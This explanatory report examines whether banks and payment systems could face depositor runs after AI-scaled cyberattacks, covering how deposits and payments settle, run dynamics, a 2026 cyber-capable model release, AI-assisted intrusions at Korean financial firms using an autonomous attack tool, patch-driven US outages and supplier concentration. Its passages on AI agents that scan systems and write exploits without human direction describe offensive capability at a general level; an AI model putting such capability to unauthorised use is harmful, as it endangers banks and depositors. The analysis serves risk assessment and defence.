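# Whether banks and payment systems can withstand AI-scaled cyberattacks without a panic among depositors

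## How bank deposits, payments and runs work

A bank run is a rush of withdrawals in which each depositor fears that others will get their money out first. Runs usually start with news of bad loans or failed investments. A cyber run starts with a cyberattack or an outage, and the bank's loans may be sound. Could an attack that leaves banks solvent still make ordinary people withdraw their money?

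Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, that the main danger from AI is the scale of attacks rather than new kinds of attack. They say AI speeds up the discovery of software weaknesses, and financial firms share so much technology that one weakness can expose many of them. Even a limited attack could start a run. In a trade-press scenario, PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack*, hijacked accounts, false balances or blocked payments affect a visible group of customers, who then move their money. So far this is mostly conjecture. KnowBe4's *Cyber Attacks Could Cause Global Bank Runs* quotes the IMF as finding no significant cyber run, only modest and somewhat persistent outflows at smaller US banks after attacks.

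### A deposit is an entry in a ledger

A bank deposit is an electronically recorded debt that the bank owes the customer, rather than cash held in the customer's name. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014) call it an IOU in *Money in the modern economy*, an introduction from the Bank of England. A customer who deposits banknotes exchanges the central bank's IOU for a commercial bank's. More often, a bank creates a new deposit by making a loan and crediting the borrower's account. The Bank of England's *How is money created?* puts deposits at 79% of the money in the UK economy and notes and coins at 3%. The other 18% is reserves, the balances that banks hold at the central bank and use to pay one another.

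So for most purposes the money is the ledger entry itself, and a customer who doubts a balance has no pile of notes in the vault to check it against.

Banks back their deposits mostly with loans. According to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Assets and Liabilities of Commercial Banks in the United States* (2026), US commercial banks owed depositors $19.2 trillion in the week ending 6 May 2026. They held $25.5 trillion of assets, including $13.8 trillion in loans and leases, $4.7 trillion in Treasury and government agency securities, and $3.2 trillion in cash, enough to cover about a sixth of the deposits.

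Liquidity means cash, plus whatever a bank can turn into cash at once without loss. Most loans are not liquid. A mortgage is repaid over decades, and a buyer who has to decide the same day has no time to study the borrowers, so will offer less than the loan is worth. Government securities sell easily, but their prices fall when interest rates rise. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026) reported that US banks had $486 billion of paper losses on their securities after the ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.44% to 5.29% in the third quarter of 2026. A bank that can hold a Treasury bond until it matures gets its face value back, but one that has to sell while the price is down takes the loss.

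None of this is a sign of trouble. In August 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, described capital and liquidity across 4,238 insured banks as strong (FDIC, 2026). But no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, and the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023) treats the risk of runs as inherent in funding long-term assets with deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice.

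### From the phone to final settlement

Suppose a customer in the United States buys a $5 coffee with Apple Pay at a café's terminal. The terminal passes the card details to a payment gateway, a company that encrypts them and sends them to the café's acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card sales. Lloyds Bank's *How online payments work* describes much the same route for purchases on a website. The acquirer sends a request through a card network, such as Mastercard, to the issuer, which is the customer's own bank. The issuer checks the card, the balance and its fraud rules, then sends its answer back along the same path. If it approves the payment, it usually places a hold on the $5. Only this approval message is instant, according to Silicon Canals, a technology news site.

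When the customer leaves with the coffee, no money has yet moved between banks. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) describes the remaining steps, based on a meeting with Mastercard officials. The café sends its approved sales to the acquirer in a batch, typically at least once a day, and the acquirer passes them to Mastercard. Mastercard sorts them by issuer and calculates the net amount each bank owes or is due. This exchange of information is called clearing. (When the customer enters a PIN, authorisation and clearing generally travel in a single message.) In settlement, which comes next, issuers pay what they owe into Mastercard's account, mostly over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire transfer service, and Mastercard pays the acquirers. The issuer then removes the hold and posts the $5 charge to the customer's account. Most merchants have their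 money within a day of submitting the sale. If an issuer fails before paying, Mastercard pays the acquirers from its own reserves, which Herbst-Murphy notes has happened.

Visa's sequence is similar, except that banks settle to an account that Visa keeps at JPMorgan, according to documentation from the payments company Increase.

A bank transfer involves fewer companies. Monzo's *How do bank payments work* (2016) describes a UK customer sending £50 to a friend at another bank over Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system. When the customer taps "send" in the app, their bank puts a hold on £50 and sends a message to VocaLink, the company that routes these payments. VocaLink reads the sort code, which identifies the friend's bank, and forwards the message there within milliseconds. The friend's bank checks that the account is open, credits it and sends back an acknowledgement.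 The customer's bank then turns the hold into a debit. This takes seconds if both banks have modern systems.

At this point the banks have not yet paid each other. They settle the net amounts three times each business day, across accounts in the Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement system (RTGS). Until then each bank relies on the others' promises to pay, so the banks set aside cash in special accounts to cover the most they could owe. The newer American system, FedNow, uses the opposite order. According to the Wisconsin Bankers Association's *The Federal Reserve’s FedNow® Service Offers New Payment Options*, the Federal Reserve moves the money between the two banks' accounts before the receiving bank credits its customer.

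The delay between approval and settlement affects what the public notices in an attack. People find out at the till within seconds if authorisation fails, but cards and apps may keep working for hours if settlement fails. The value of the payments disrupted is also a poor guide to how alarmed people will be. According to figures in the Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*, Faster Payments, Visa and Mastercard together settled about £5.5 billion net through RTGS on an average day in 2024, out of a total of £747 billion. Households depend on these systems to buy food, yet they account for less than 1% of the net value settled, although netting hides much of the underlying traffic.

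### Insolvent, illiquid and offline

A customer whose card is declined cannot tell whether the gateway, the acquirer, the network or the bank has failed, and may well conclude that "the bank has gone under". That phrase conflates three conditions that have different remedies.

| Condition | What is wrong | Who deals with it in the US | Who deals with it in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvent | The bank's assets are worth less than its debts | The state or federal authority that chartered the bank closes it, and the FDIC takes over as receiver | The Bank of England, as resolution authority |
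| Illiquid (short of cash) | The assets are worth enough, but the bank cannot turn them into cash in time | The Federal Reserve lends against collateral | The Bank of England lends against collateral |
| Offline | The systems that show balances or send payments are down | The bank and its suppliers make the repair; its federal supervisor oversees them | The bank and its suppliers make the repair; the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them |

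The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows how authorities respond to a run. According to the FDIC, $42 billion of deposits had left the bank by the end of 9 March 2023. California's banking regulator closed it the next morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver. Two days later the Federal Reserve announced a programme to lend to other banks against their securities at face value, so they would not have to sell them at a loss.

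Nothing in that sequence would help much with an outage. The central bank can lend to an offline bank, and the loan may reassure the bank's creditors, but it will not restore the bank's systems. No authority takes over and runs an offline bank's computers the way the FDIC takes over an insolvent bank.

One of these conditions can also lead to another. When a bank comes back online, many customers may withdraw their money and leave it short of cash. It may then have to sell loans at a discount, and if the discounts are deep enough, it becomes insolvent. Economists disagree about how often such sales cause insolvency. *Bank Runs and Failures*, a set of lecture notes, contrasts a liquidity view, in which runs destroy sound banks by forcing them to sell assets at a discount, with a solvency view, in which banks fail because of losses they have already suffered, whether or not depositors run.

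The historical record leans towards the solvency view. *Bank Failures* (2026) finds that banks that failed after a run had fundamentals about as weak as those of banks that failed without one, and that runs did not bring down observably stronger banks. Creditors of failed US banks historically recovered 75% of what they were owed on average, even where a run came first, which suggests that many of these banks owed more than their assets were worth. This is fairly reassuring for a healthy bank facing a run after a cyberattack, but less so for a solvent but fragile one, because the same evidence cannot separate the effect of the run from that of the losses in such cases. Even if a bank survives a run, the run can do considerable harm, for instance to payrolls.

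### Three kinds of cyber incident

Attacks differ in how much reason they give anyone to withdraw.

A **data breach** is the theft or exposure of customer information that leaves money and services untouched. In 2019 an intruder copied personal data on about 100 million people in the United States from Capital One, much of it from credit card applications. Customers had reason to worry about fraud and identity theft, but their account balances were unaffected.

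An **availability attack** stops a service from working. In late 2012 attackers flooded the websites of several large US banks, including Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, with junk traffic, and at times customers could not log in. The banks' ledgers were intact, and service returned when the traffic stopped or the banks filtered it out.

An **integrity attack** alters or destroys records, so that nobody can trust the balances. In April 2011 attackers deleted data from servers at NongHyup, a South Korean bank, and customers spent days without full service. In February 2020 Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned that an incident that encrypted or destroyed account balances at a major bank could cause a liquidity crisis, according to CyberCube's *ECB Fears Over Financial Liquidity Cyber Risk a Prescient Warning*.

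When criminals encrypt a bank's ledger for ransom, the attack falls between the last two categories. The ledger is unavailable at first. The incident ends as an outage if the bank has a clean, recent copy, and as a dispute about who owns what if the copies are stale or corrupt. In the first hours, customers won't know which of these they are facing, and the bank may not know either.

### Why someone might run from a sound bank

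A bank pays withdrawals in full, in the order they arrive, until its liquidity runs out. It then has to sell loans quickly for less than they are worth, and the loss falls on the depositors still waiting. Even a depositor who has studied the bank and thinks its loans are good therefore has to guess how many others will withdraw, and they are making the same guess about her.

A depositor who moves her money when there is no run loses a few minutes and perhaps a little interest, but if she stays and everyone else leaves, she could lose part of her savings or be unable to reach them for weeks. Even a small chance of a run can therefore make leaving the sensible choice, and if enough people leave, they cause the run they feared. The FDIC calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If everyone instead expects everyone else to stay, staying is sensible and the bank carries on.

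Deposit insurance, which repays depositors up to a limit when their bank fails, exists largely to stop depositors from reasoning this way. The FDIC says that insured depositors have no incentive to run out of fear that their deposits are at risk. That is convincing if they fear losing their money, but less so if they fear losing access to it. A family with $3,000 in the bank, all of it insured, may be sure of getting every dollar back and still want to withdraw $500 tonight because the rent is due on Friday and the app might be down by then. Withdrawing early protects them from a delay rather than a loss. Fear of such a delay is the most likely way an attack on solvent banks could lead ordinary households to withdraw money.

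An attack that takes down a bank's payment systems can also stop depositors from withdrawing their money. While the systems are down, depositors gain nothing by trying to withdraw before others do. They may wait, or they may turn to whatever still works, including accounts at banks that have not been attacked.

Duffie and Younger (2019), in a working paper for the Brookings Institution, explain how a cyberattack on one bank can cause withdrawals at others. Credible reports of a serious attack on Bank A lead Bank B's customers to think that Bank B is more likely to be under attack too. Some withdraw their money as a precaution. Others expect those withdrawals and withdraw as well, even if they doubt that Bank B has been attacked. Bank B then has a liquidity problem even though no one has breached its systems. The argument concerns wholesale depositors, such as companies and investment funds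 with very large balances. It applies only partly to households, which have less at stake and more of their deposits insured.

How far a run can spread depends partly on where the money goes. When a customer transfers a deposit from Bank B to Bank C, Bank B loses reserves at the central bank and Bank C gains them. Bank B may be in serious difficulty, but the banking system as a whole has the same reserves as before. When customers withdraw banknotes, the money leaves the banks altogether. McLeay and colleagues explain that the Bank of England stands ready to swap commercial banks' reserves for as many notes as the public wants. This addresses the supply of notes, but they still have to reach cash machines by the evening.

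In a model that Riordan (2024) presented at a European Central Bank supervision event, a bank's exposure to cyberattacks depends on rollover risk, the risk that the people funding the bank will not leave their money in. When this risk is low, an attack can bring the bank down only through the direct damage it does, but when it is high, an attack can set off a run that needlessly destroys value. The bank in the model also spends too little on cybersecurity, because others bear part of the cost of its distress.

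## What AI has changed in attacks on banks

The bank in Riordan's model spends too little on security. Until recently, such a bank was partly protected because few people were able to attack it. Breaking in took someone who could find a flaw in its software, work out how to use it and try something else when that failed. A person with those skills could attack only so many banks in a year. AI systems now do much of this work for people who never had the skills.

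### Cheaper, faster and more numerous

Intruders start by looking for a way in, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or a forgotten machine that still connects to the bank's network. If they find a software flaw, they also need an exploit, which is a working method of using it. Once inside, they look for data to steal, records to alter or services to shut down.

The best-documented savings of time and labour from AI are in the early steps of an attack. BullWall, a security company, reports a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, that AI models can now write a usable exploit in minutes or hours, when human experts used to need days or weeks. AI agents, which take actions by themselves, also save labour in the search for weak points. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial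 cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) describes an agent that scans a system, adjusts its approach to what it finds and moves on to the next target, where a person would have worked through the systems one at a time.

Lowering the cost of each attempt can increase the number of break-ins even if the attacks become no more sophisticated. As an invented example, suppose a gang has $100,000, each serious attempt on a firm costs $1,000, and one attempt in 500 succeeds. The gang can make 100 attempts, and probably all of them fail. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the same money buys 10,000 attempts and about 20 successes. It also becomes worthwhile to attack a small savings bank that would never have repaid a month of an expert's time.

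Attackers were already relying more on unpatched software before the strongest AI models appeared. American Banker's *Cyber criminals are moving faster than banks or regulators* summarises the latest annual breach report from Verizon, the telecoms company. For the first time in the report's 19 years, unpatched software was the most common way for attackers to get into systems, ahead of stolen credentials. Verizon counted 3,809 incidents at financial and insurance companies between November 2024 and October 2025, with 1,300 confirmed data breaches.

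British figures also rose early. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations through serious attacks, handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Those counts cover the whole economy, not just banks, and don't show how much of the rise was due to AI. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to better ones.

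### Mythos and the race to repair

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of users. The model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, even when non-experts used it, according to the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic later reported that the model had found more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities.

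The release alarmed central banks and finance ministries, and their concern went well beyond browsers. Banks, and the companies that move payments between them, run their own programs on the same operating systems as everyone else. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money, and that this danger helped to draw in Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. In Europe, the ESRB issued its warning and the European Central Bank's supervisory arm wrote to banks. BullWall reads both documents as being about how quickly a bank can repair its software. *Banks race to patch new cyber vulnerabilities, and other cybersecurity news* (Joshi, 2026) reports that by May, US banks were racing to fix the weaknesses that Mythos had exposed.

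The IMF argued on 7 May that attackers have the advantage because they can find and exploit a flaw faster than defenders can repair it. Repairs are slow because they take several steps. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker, which by convention has around 90 days to write a fix, called a patch, before the finder makes the flaw public. Each bank then has to test and install the patch. Moneywise, a personal finance site, says this last stage takes days or weeks and calls the delay the "patch gap".

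Banks have good reason to test a patch before installing it, since one that works on a laptop may stop a twenty-year-old payroll system from communicating with the ledger. But once the maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, and AI speeds up that study. A bank can therefore be most exposed during the weeks it spends testing.

Everything so far would also apply to a hospital or a shop. But banks share so much technology that the same security gap opens at many of them at once. The IMF thinks an extreme incident could then strain their funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt markets. This is the IMF's reasoning about a danger, and it gives no estimate of how often it might happen.

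Microsoft's figures support the first part of the argument. Its monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fixes are good news in one sense, but they also mean roughly eight times as much work for the banks that have to test and install them.

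According to the IMF, two things were still helping to protect banks in May: few people had access to the most capable models, and banks use closed, specialised software, which is harder to attack than open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly as more developers trained such models and as capabilities spread or leaked.

The first has eroded much as the IMF expected. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the agencies expected the public to have broad access to advanced hacking capabilities within the year, whatever AI companies did to restrict them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes cyber security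 agencies statement* (2026) adds that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date in months. By autumn, the attackers the NCSC described were getting by with cheap open models and resold access.

The protection banks get from closed software is harder to judge. An attacker who cannot read a bank's ledger program has to probe it from outside, which is slower and easier to notice. But this does much less to protect the ordinary machines around the program, the kind that intruders in South Korea targeted in October 2026.

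### The Korean intrusions of October 2026

On Thursday 1 October, South Korean financial firms began to report that intruders had taken customer data. On Sunday, President Lee Jae Myung ordered an investigation, and the financial authorities held an emergency meeting with the heads of Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, three of the country's largest commercial banks. By Monday, seven firms, including those three banks, had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people.

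On 14 October the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's main financial regulator, raised the count to 16 firms hit by AI-driven cyberattacks and about 100,000 records exposed. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) lists four banks, four savings banks, two credit finance companies, two online investment firms, an electronic payments provider, two cryptocurrency businesses and the federation of community credit cooperatives. The number of people affected varied widely between banks. Shinhan reported about 25,000, KB Kookmin 119 and Hana 89, according to *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

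The intruders, who investigators believe are based overseas, repeatedly probed less protected systems used by employees, outside contractors and loan agents, rather than attacking the banks' core networks directly. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before, but the attackers seem to have bypassed most of the defences this paid for.

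The evidence that AI was involved is good but circumstantial. Investigators found traces of ARTEX AI, an open-source program that tries to break into systems without human direction, on a server they think the attackers used. Its makers offer it for security testing, but it works just as well for someone who has no permission to test. ARTEX AI is a Chinese-language tool, which does not mean the attacks came from China. The attackers also hit many firms in quick succession, which fits an automated search. However, they probably relied in part on credential stuffing, which means trying usernames and passwords stolen from one service on another, and criminals did that long before AI agents existed. Regulators still describe the attacks as suspected AI attacks and are investigating whether a single group carried them out.

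Whatever the attackers used, many firms had left them openings. Regulators had reviewed 555 financial companies by 8 October and found deficiencies at 130 (23.4%). Firms had missed security updates, failed to watch systems that manufacturers no longer supported, lacked round-the-clock monitoring, or left weak login checks on systems exposed to the outside world. A patient human intruder could have used any of these openings, but few would have tried so many firms in a fortnight. The Korean case therefore fits the view of Adrian and colleagues that scale matters more than new kinds of attack.

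The intruders took names, contact details, resident registration numbers and, in some cases, customers' annual income and loan limits, but did not reach the systems that hold balances or move money. Regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked. The commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said there was no sign that the stolen data could be used directly to make unauthorised payments, though criminals might use it for phone and text-message scams. Nobody had confirmed any customer losses by 19 October, when the heads of five banks appeared before the National Assembly. Even so, deposits fell after the attacks.

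This is only weak evidence that the core ledgers are strong. The attackers found easier targets and apparently didn't attack the ledgers directly, so nobody learned how well the ledgers would have held up. It's also unclear how far good management explains why some firms escaped and others didn't. NH NongHyup, whose servers attackers had wiped in 2011, reported no customer breach this time. Woori Bank reported none either, and its chief executive told the Assembly that the bank faces around 200 hacking attempts a day and considered itself fortunate.

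### The US outages of November 2026

A month later, many Americans had trouble with their banks, and the likeliest cause was the banks' own repairs.

On Monday 16 November, customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank reported problems getting into their accounts, and others complained about Zelle, a service for sending money between people. Rahmanan (2026), in *Major banks go down in America's everything-is-broken era*, reports that Chase blamed a technical issue for delayed transactions and said customers could still reach their accounts and funds. The timing made people suspicious because, in the preceding days, a Microsoft failure had disrupted email in more than 70 countries and territories, and the Federal Aviation Administration had stopped flights nationwide for about four hours. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive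 networks, lost its own classified network at around the same time.

Officials denied that the disruption was an attack. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, as "98 percent" certain that it was not. He blamed new technology running on very old computer systems. The Washington Sun then reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress in private that banks and agencies had used AI models to look for flaws in their own systems and had found a great many. They said the banks and agencies rushed out fixes because they knew attackers had similar tools, and the volume of changes temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

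That account came from three unnamed people, and banks have an obvious interest in an explanation that involves no intruder. Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, has since given much the same account. He said that real-time security patching, prompted by AI, caused the recent glitches and that customers' money was safe, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. None of the companies or agencies involved has described its outage as an attack, and most blamed upgrades that went wrong.

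Administration officials also said the outages were unconnected. This is compatible with the patching explanation, because two organisations hurrying to fix flaws for the same reason can each break their own systems in the same week. Bessent urged Americans to see the outages as a kind of vaccine (Francis, 2026, *Trump Goon Mocked for His Bizarre Pep Talk on Outage Chaos*), presumably meaning that a small harm now would prevent a larger one later.

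The risk that installing fixes will cause an outage depends on how many changes a bank makes and how often they fail. Suppose a bank installs each fix 30 days after its release and makes 10 changes a month, each with a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. Alarmed by AI, it cuts the delay to 3 days. Its suppliers are also finding more flaws, so it now makes 200 changes a month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
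| Days from release of a fix to installation | 30 | 3 |
| Changes per month | 10 | 200 |
| Chance that one change causes an outage | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected outages per month | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one outage in a month | 5% | 63% |
| Exposure per month, in flaw-days | 300 | 600 |

The expected number of outages is the number of changes multiplied by the failure rate. The bank used to cause an outage about once every 20 months, and now causes one about once a month. To get back to one every 20 months while making 200 changes a month, it would have to cut failures from one change in 200 to one in 4,000. Hurrying probably raises the failure rate, since the easiest way to save time is to test less.

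The last row of the table gives the bank's exposure in flaw-days, assuming that each change repairs one flaw. A flaw-day is one flaw left unrepaired for one day. Each flaw now stays open for a tenth as long as before, which helps against an attacker who needs a week to exploit it. But there are twenty times as many flaws, so the bank's total exposure has doubled. On the old 30-day schedule it would have been 6,000 flaw-days, so this bank is right to hurry, even though it has more outages and more exposure than it had a year earlier.

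When a bank patches its software to defend against AI-enabled attacks, a failed patch can stop cards working and alarm customers just as an attack that takes its systems offline would. But the bank can undo the patch, usually within hours, and it knows that no one has tampered with its records.

### The encryption alarm

In the last two weeks of November a different fear spread, that an AI company had secretly broken the mathematics that protects online banking.

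When a customer opens a banking app, the phone and the bank's server use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret code and to check that the server belongs to the bank. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the difficulty of working out two large prime numbers from their product. A person who could do this quickly might impersonate a bank or forge a signed instruction, which would be more serious than reading a customer's statement.

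The rumour grew from very little. Someone noticed that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, had set up a web page for a statement it had not yet published. Elon Musk said he was hearing that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048, the standard version of RSA encryption. On the morning of Monday 30 November, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said it was examining such claims (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*).

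Later that day Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal version of its Claude model, and none of the results broke RSA. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes a new way to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and even against the standards' weakest settings it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with more than 300 digits. The review group called the attack "galactic", a computer scientist's word for a method that is better in theory but useless in practice. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based cryptography, the family of methods to which both standards belong.

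Anthropic had published earlier attacks in July, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, and these did not affect any system in use either.

| Method | What it is for | What the AI research did |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Proving identity and agreeing keys online | Nothing; the rumour was false |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Doing the same jobs in a way that resists quantum computers | Found a theoretical quantum attack, far too costly to run |
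| HAWK | A signature scheme built to resist quantum computers | Weakened it significantly |
| AES | Scrambling the data itself | Found a new attack on a cut-down version, not the full cipher |

On 2 December the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a narrow threat or a later one. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the NSA did not specify which systems it meant. The NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,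 backed a faster move.

An adversary can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until a better method of breaking it arrives, which is one reason for urgency. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026). For a bank, this endangers the privacy of old records more than the accuracy of today's balances. The review group advised organisations to combine encryption methods that rest on different mathematics, so that no single discovery defeats them all. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses ML-KEM, typically combined with an older method.

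For banks, though, replacing encryption means more changes to old systems, and each change carries a small chance of an outage.

### What defenders gain

Banks can use the same models as their attackers, and in some ways use them better. A bank can give an AI system the full code of its own programs, a map of its network and permission to try everything, none of which an outsider has. Closed software helps most here, because only the defender's model can read the code. The IMF also expects AI to catch flaws while programmers are still writing the software, when a repair costs little and no bank has yet installed the faulty version.

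AI companies have differed on how to give defenders this advantage. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a controlled group. The IMF describes OpenAI's restricted cyber version of GPT-5.5 as a bet that attacks will grow anyway, so it is best to equip verified defenders quickly and at scale.

The NCSC said in November 2026 that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The Korean review supports this, since the deficiencies it found were mostly failures of routine maintenance. An AI agent that can make thousands of attempts is not much of a threat to a firm that has fixed all its weaknesses.

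But keeping them all locked is hard when attempts are this frequent. If a bank like Woori faces 200 attempts a day and its defences stop 99.9% of them, one still gets through every five days on average. Good practice also includes installing patches promptly, but doing so seems to have brought down banks' services in November. A large bank can afford the staff and duplicate test systems to patch both quickly and carefully, but a small savings bank often can't, and cheap automated attacks have made it a more attractive target than it used to be.

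Hana Bank promised the National Assembly a bigger security budget, more staff and AI-based defences, and Korea's financial supervisor said it would encourage other firms to use AI for defence too. Adrian and colleagues doubt that banks will spend enough without such pressure, because their private incentives to manage cyber risk are limited. They also want banks to limit the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how much an intruder can reach. For example, a bank can keep the systems that loan agents use separate from the ledger, so that one stolen password exposes some customer records but no balances. A bank has much less control over a supplier's software, because it must wait for the supplier to find the flaw and send the fix.

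## How shared cloud, software and payment providers spread a failure

A small American bank usually rents most of its technology. One company runs its ledger, another hosts its app and a third protects its computers from malware. If one of these suppliers fails, the banks that rely on it have outages at the same time, even if they have patched all their own machines. Banks that don't use the supplier can also suffer if they are waiting for payments from banks that do.

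### Where banks share suppliers

At least six kinds of supplier serve many banks at once. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives market shares for cloud hosting, the rental of computers in someone else's data centres. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, has published market shares for core processors, the companies that run many banks' account ledgers. For AI models, *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) cites a 2024 Bank of England survey. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) uses 2018 records to measure how much of the money moving between US banks comes from the few busiest banks.

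| Layer | What it does for a bank | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | Runs apps, websites and some ledgers | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% of world spending, all industries, third quarter of 2026 |
| Core processing | Keeps the account ledger | Fiserv 42%, Jack Henry 21%, FIS 9% of US banks |
| Security software | Watches for intruders and malware | CrowdStrike and Microsoft are among the largest; no dependable shares for banks alone |
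| Card networks | Pass card payments between banks | Visa carries more than 60% of US debit transactions, according to the Justice Department in 2024 |
| Interbank settlement | Moves money between banks' accounts at the central bank | The central bank itself (Fedwire in the US, RTGS in the UK); five banks send almost half the value on Fedwire |
| AI models | Screen payments, answer customers, write code | Three companies supply 44% of the outside models at UK financial firms, up from 18% in 2022 |

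Core processing matters most to depositors because their money is an entry in the ledger it maintains. The shares in that row count banks rather than deposits. The very largest banks mostly run their own ledgers, so the three companies process a smaller share of the country's deposits than their combined 72% of banks suggests.

These providers also depend on one another. A core processor may run its programs on Amazon's computers and protect them with CrowdStrike's software, so two banks that chose different core processors can still share a weak point without knowing it. Eisenbach and colleagues note that banks find it hard to check their suppliers' resilience, let alone that of their suppliers' suppliers.

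### Ten scattered failures, or 250 at once

Suppose a country has 1,000 banks, each with its own systems and a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. If the outages are independent, so that an outage at one bank doesn't make an outage at another more likely, about 10 banks will have one in an average year, spread across the country and over the year.

Now suppose the same banks rent their systems from four providers, with 250 banks on each, and each provider has a 1% chance of a serious outage. The expected number of banks that go down is still 10 (4 × 1% × 250). But the banks now fail in blocks of 250, and the chance that at least one block fails is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%.

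| In one year | 1,000 separate systems | Four shared providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks with an outage | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no bank has one | 0.004% | 96% |
| Chance that 20 or more do | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Chance that 250 or more do | Practically zero | 3.9% |
| Chance that 500 or more do | Practically zero | 0.06% |

A regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference between the two countries. In the country with shared providers, many years without an outage are poor evidence of safety, because the chance of going 20 years without one is about 45%.

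Real providers differ in size. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. With shares as fractions, four equal providers give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1,000 separate, equally sized systems give 0.001.

If each provider fails independently with probability *p*, the variance of the share of banks offline is *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by the concentration index, which is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. In US core processing, Fiserv, Jack Henry and FIS alone contribute 0.42² + 0.21² + 0.09², or about 0.23, so the market is nearly as concentrated as one split equally among four providers (0.25). The index for the world cloud market is about 0.13.

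That comparison is rough. Fiserv's 42% is spread over several programs, including Premier, Precision and DNA, which wouldn't necessarily fail together. If only one of them failed, the damage would be smaller than the index implies. But if Fiserv and one of its rivals used the same cloud region or security software, both could fail at once, and the true concentration would be higher than the shares show.

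Shared AI models create the same problem less obviously. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show mathematically that when many AI agents run on one underlying model, adding more agents does not reduce the harm from a flaw in that model, because the new agents share the flaw. Their numbers are illustrative, so the result does not show how likely such a flaw is. Suppose a new version of a popular model starts to mistake payroll transfers for fraud. Every bank that screens payments with it might block wages on the same day, even though the banks' computers were running normally.

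Common suppliers also give depositors more reason to worry when another bank is attacked. In Duffie and Younger's account, customers of Bank B withdraw because an attack on Bank A makes them think B is in danger too. They are probably wrong if the two banks have nothing in common, but they may be right if both use the same core processor. Hardly any of them could find out whether the banks share one.

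### Money that arrives and cannot leave

Large payments between US banks mostly go over Fedwire. The Federal Reserve moves the money when the sending bank's instruction arrives, even if all the receiving bank's computers are off. A bank that has lost its connection to Fedwire therefore keeps receiving money but pays none out.

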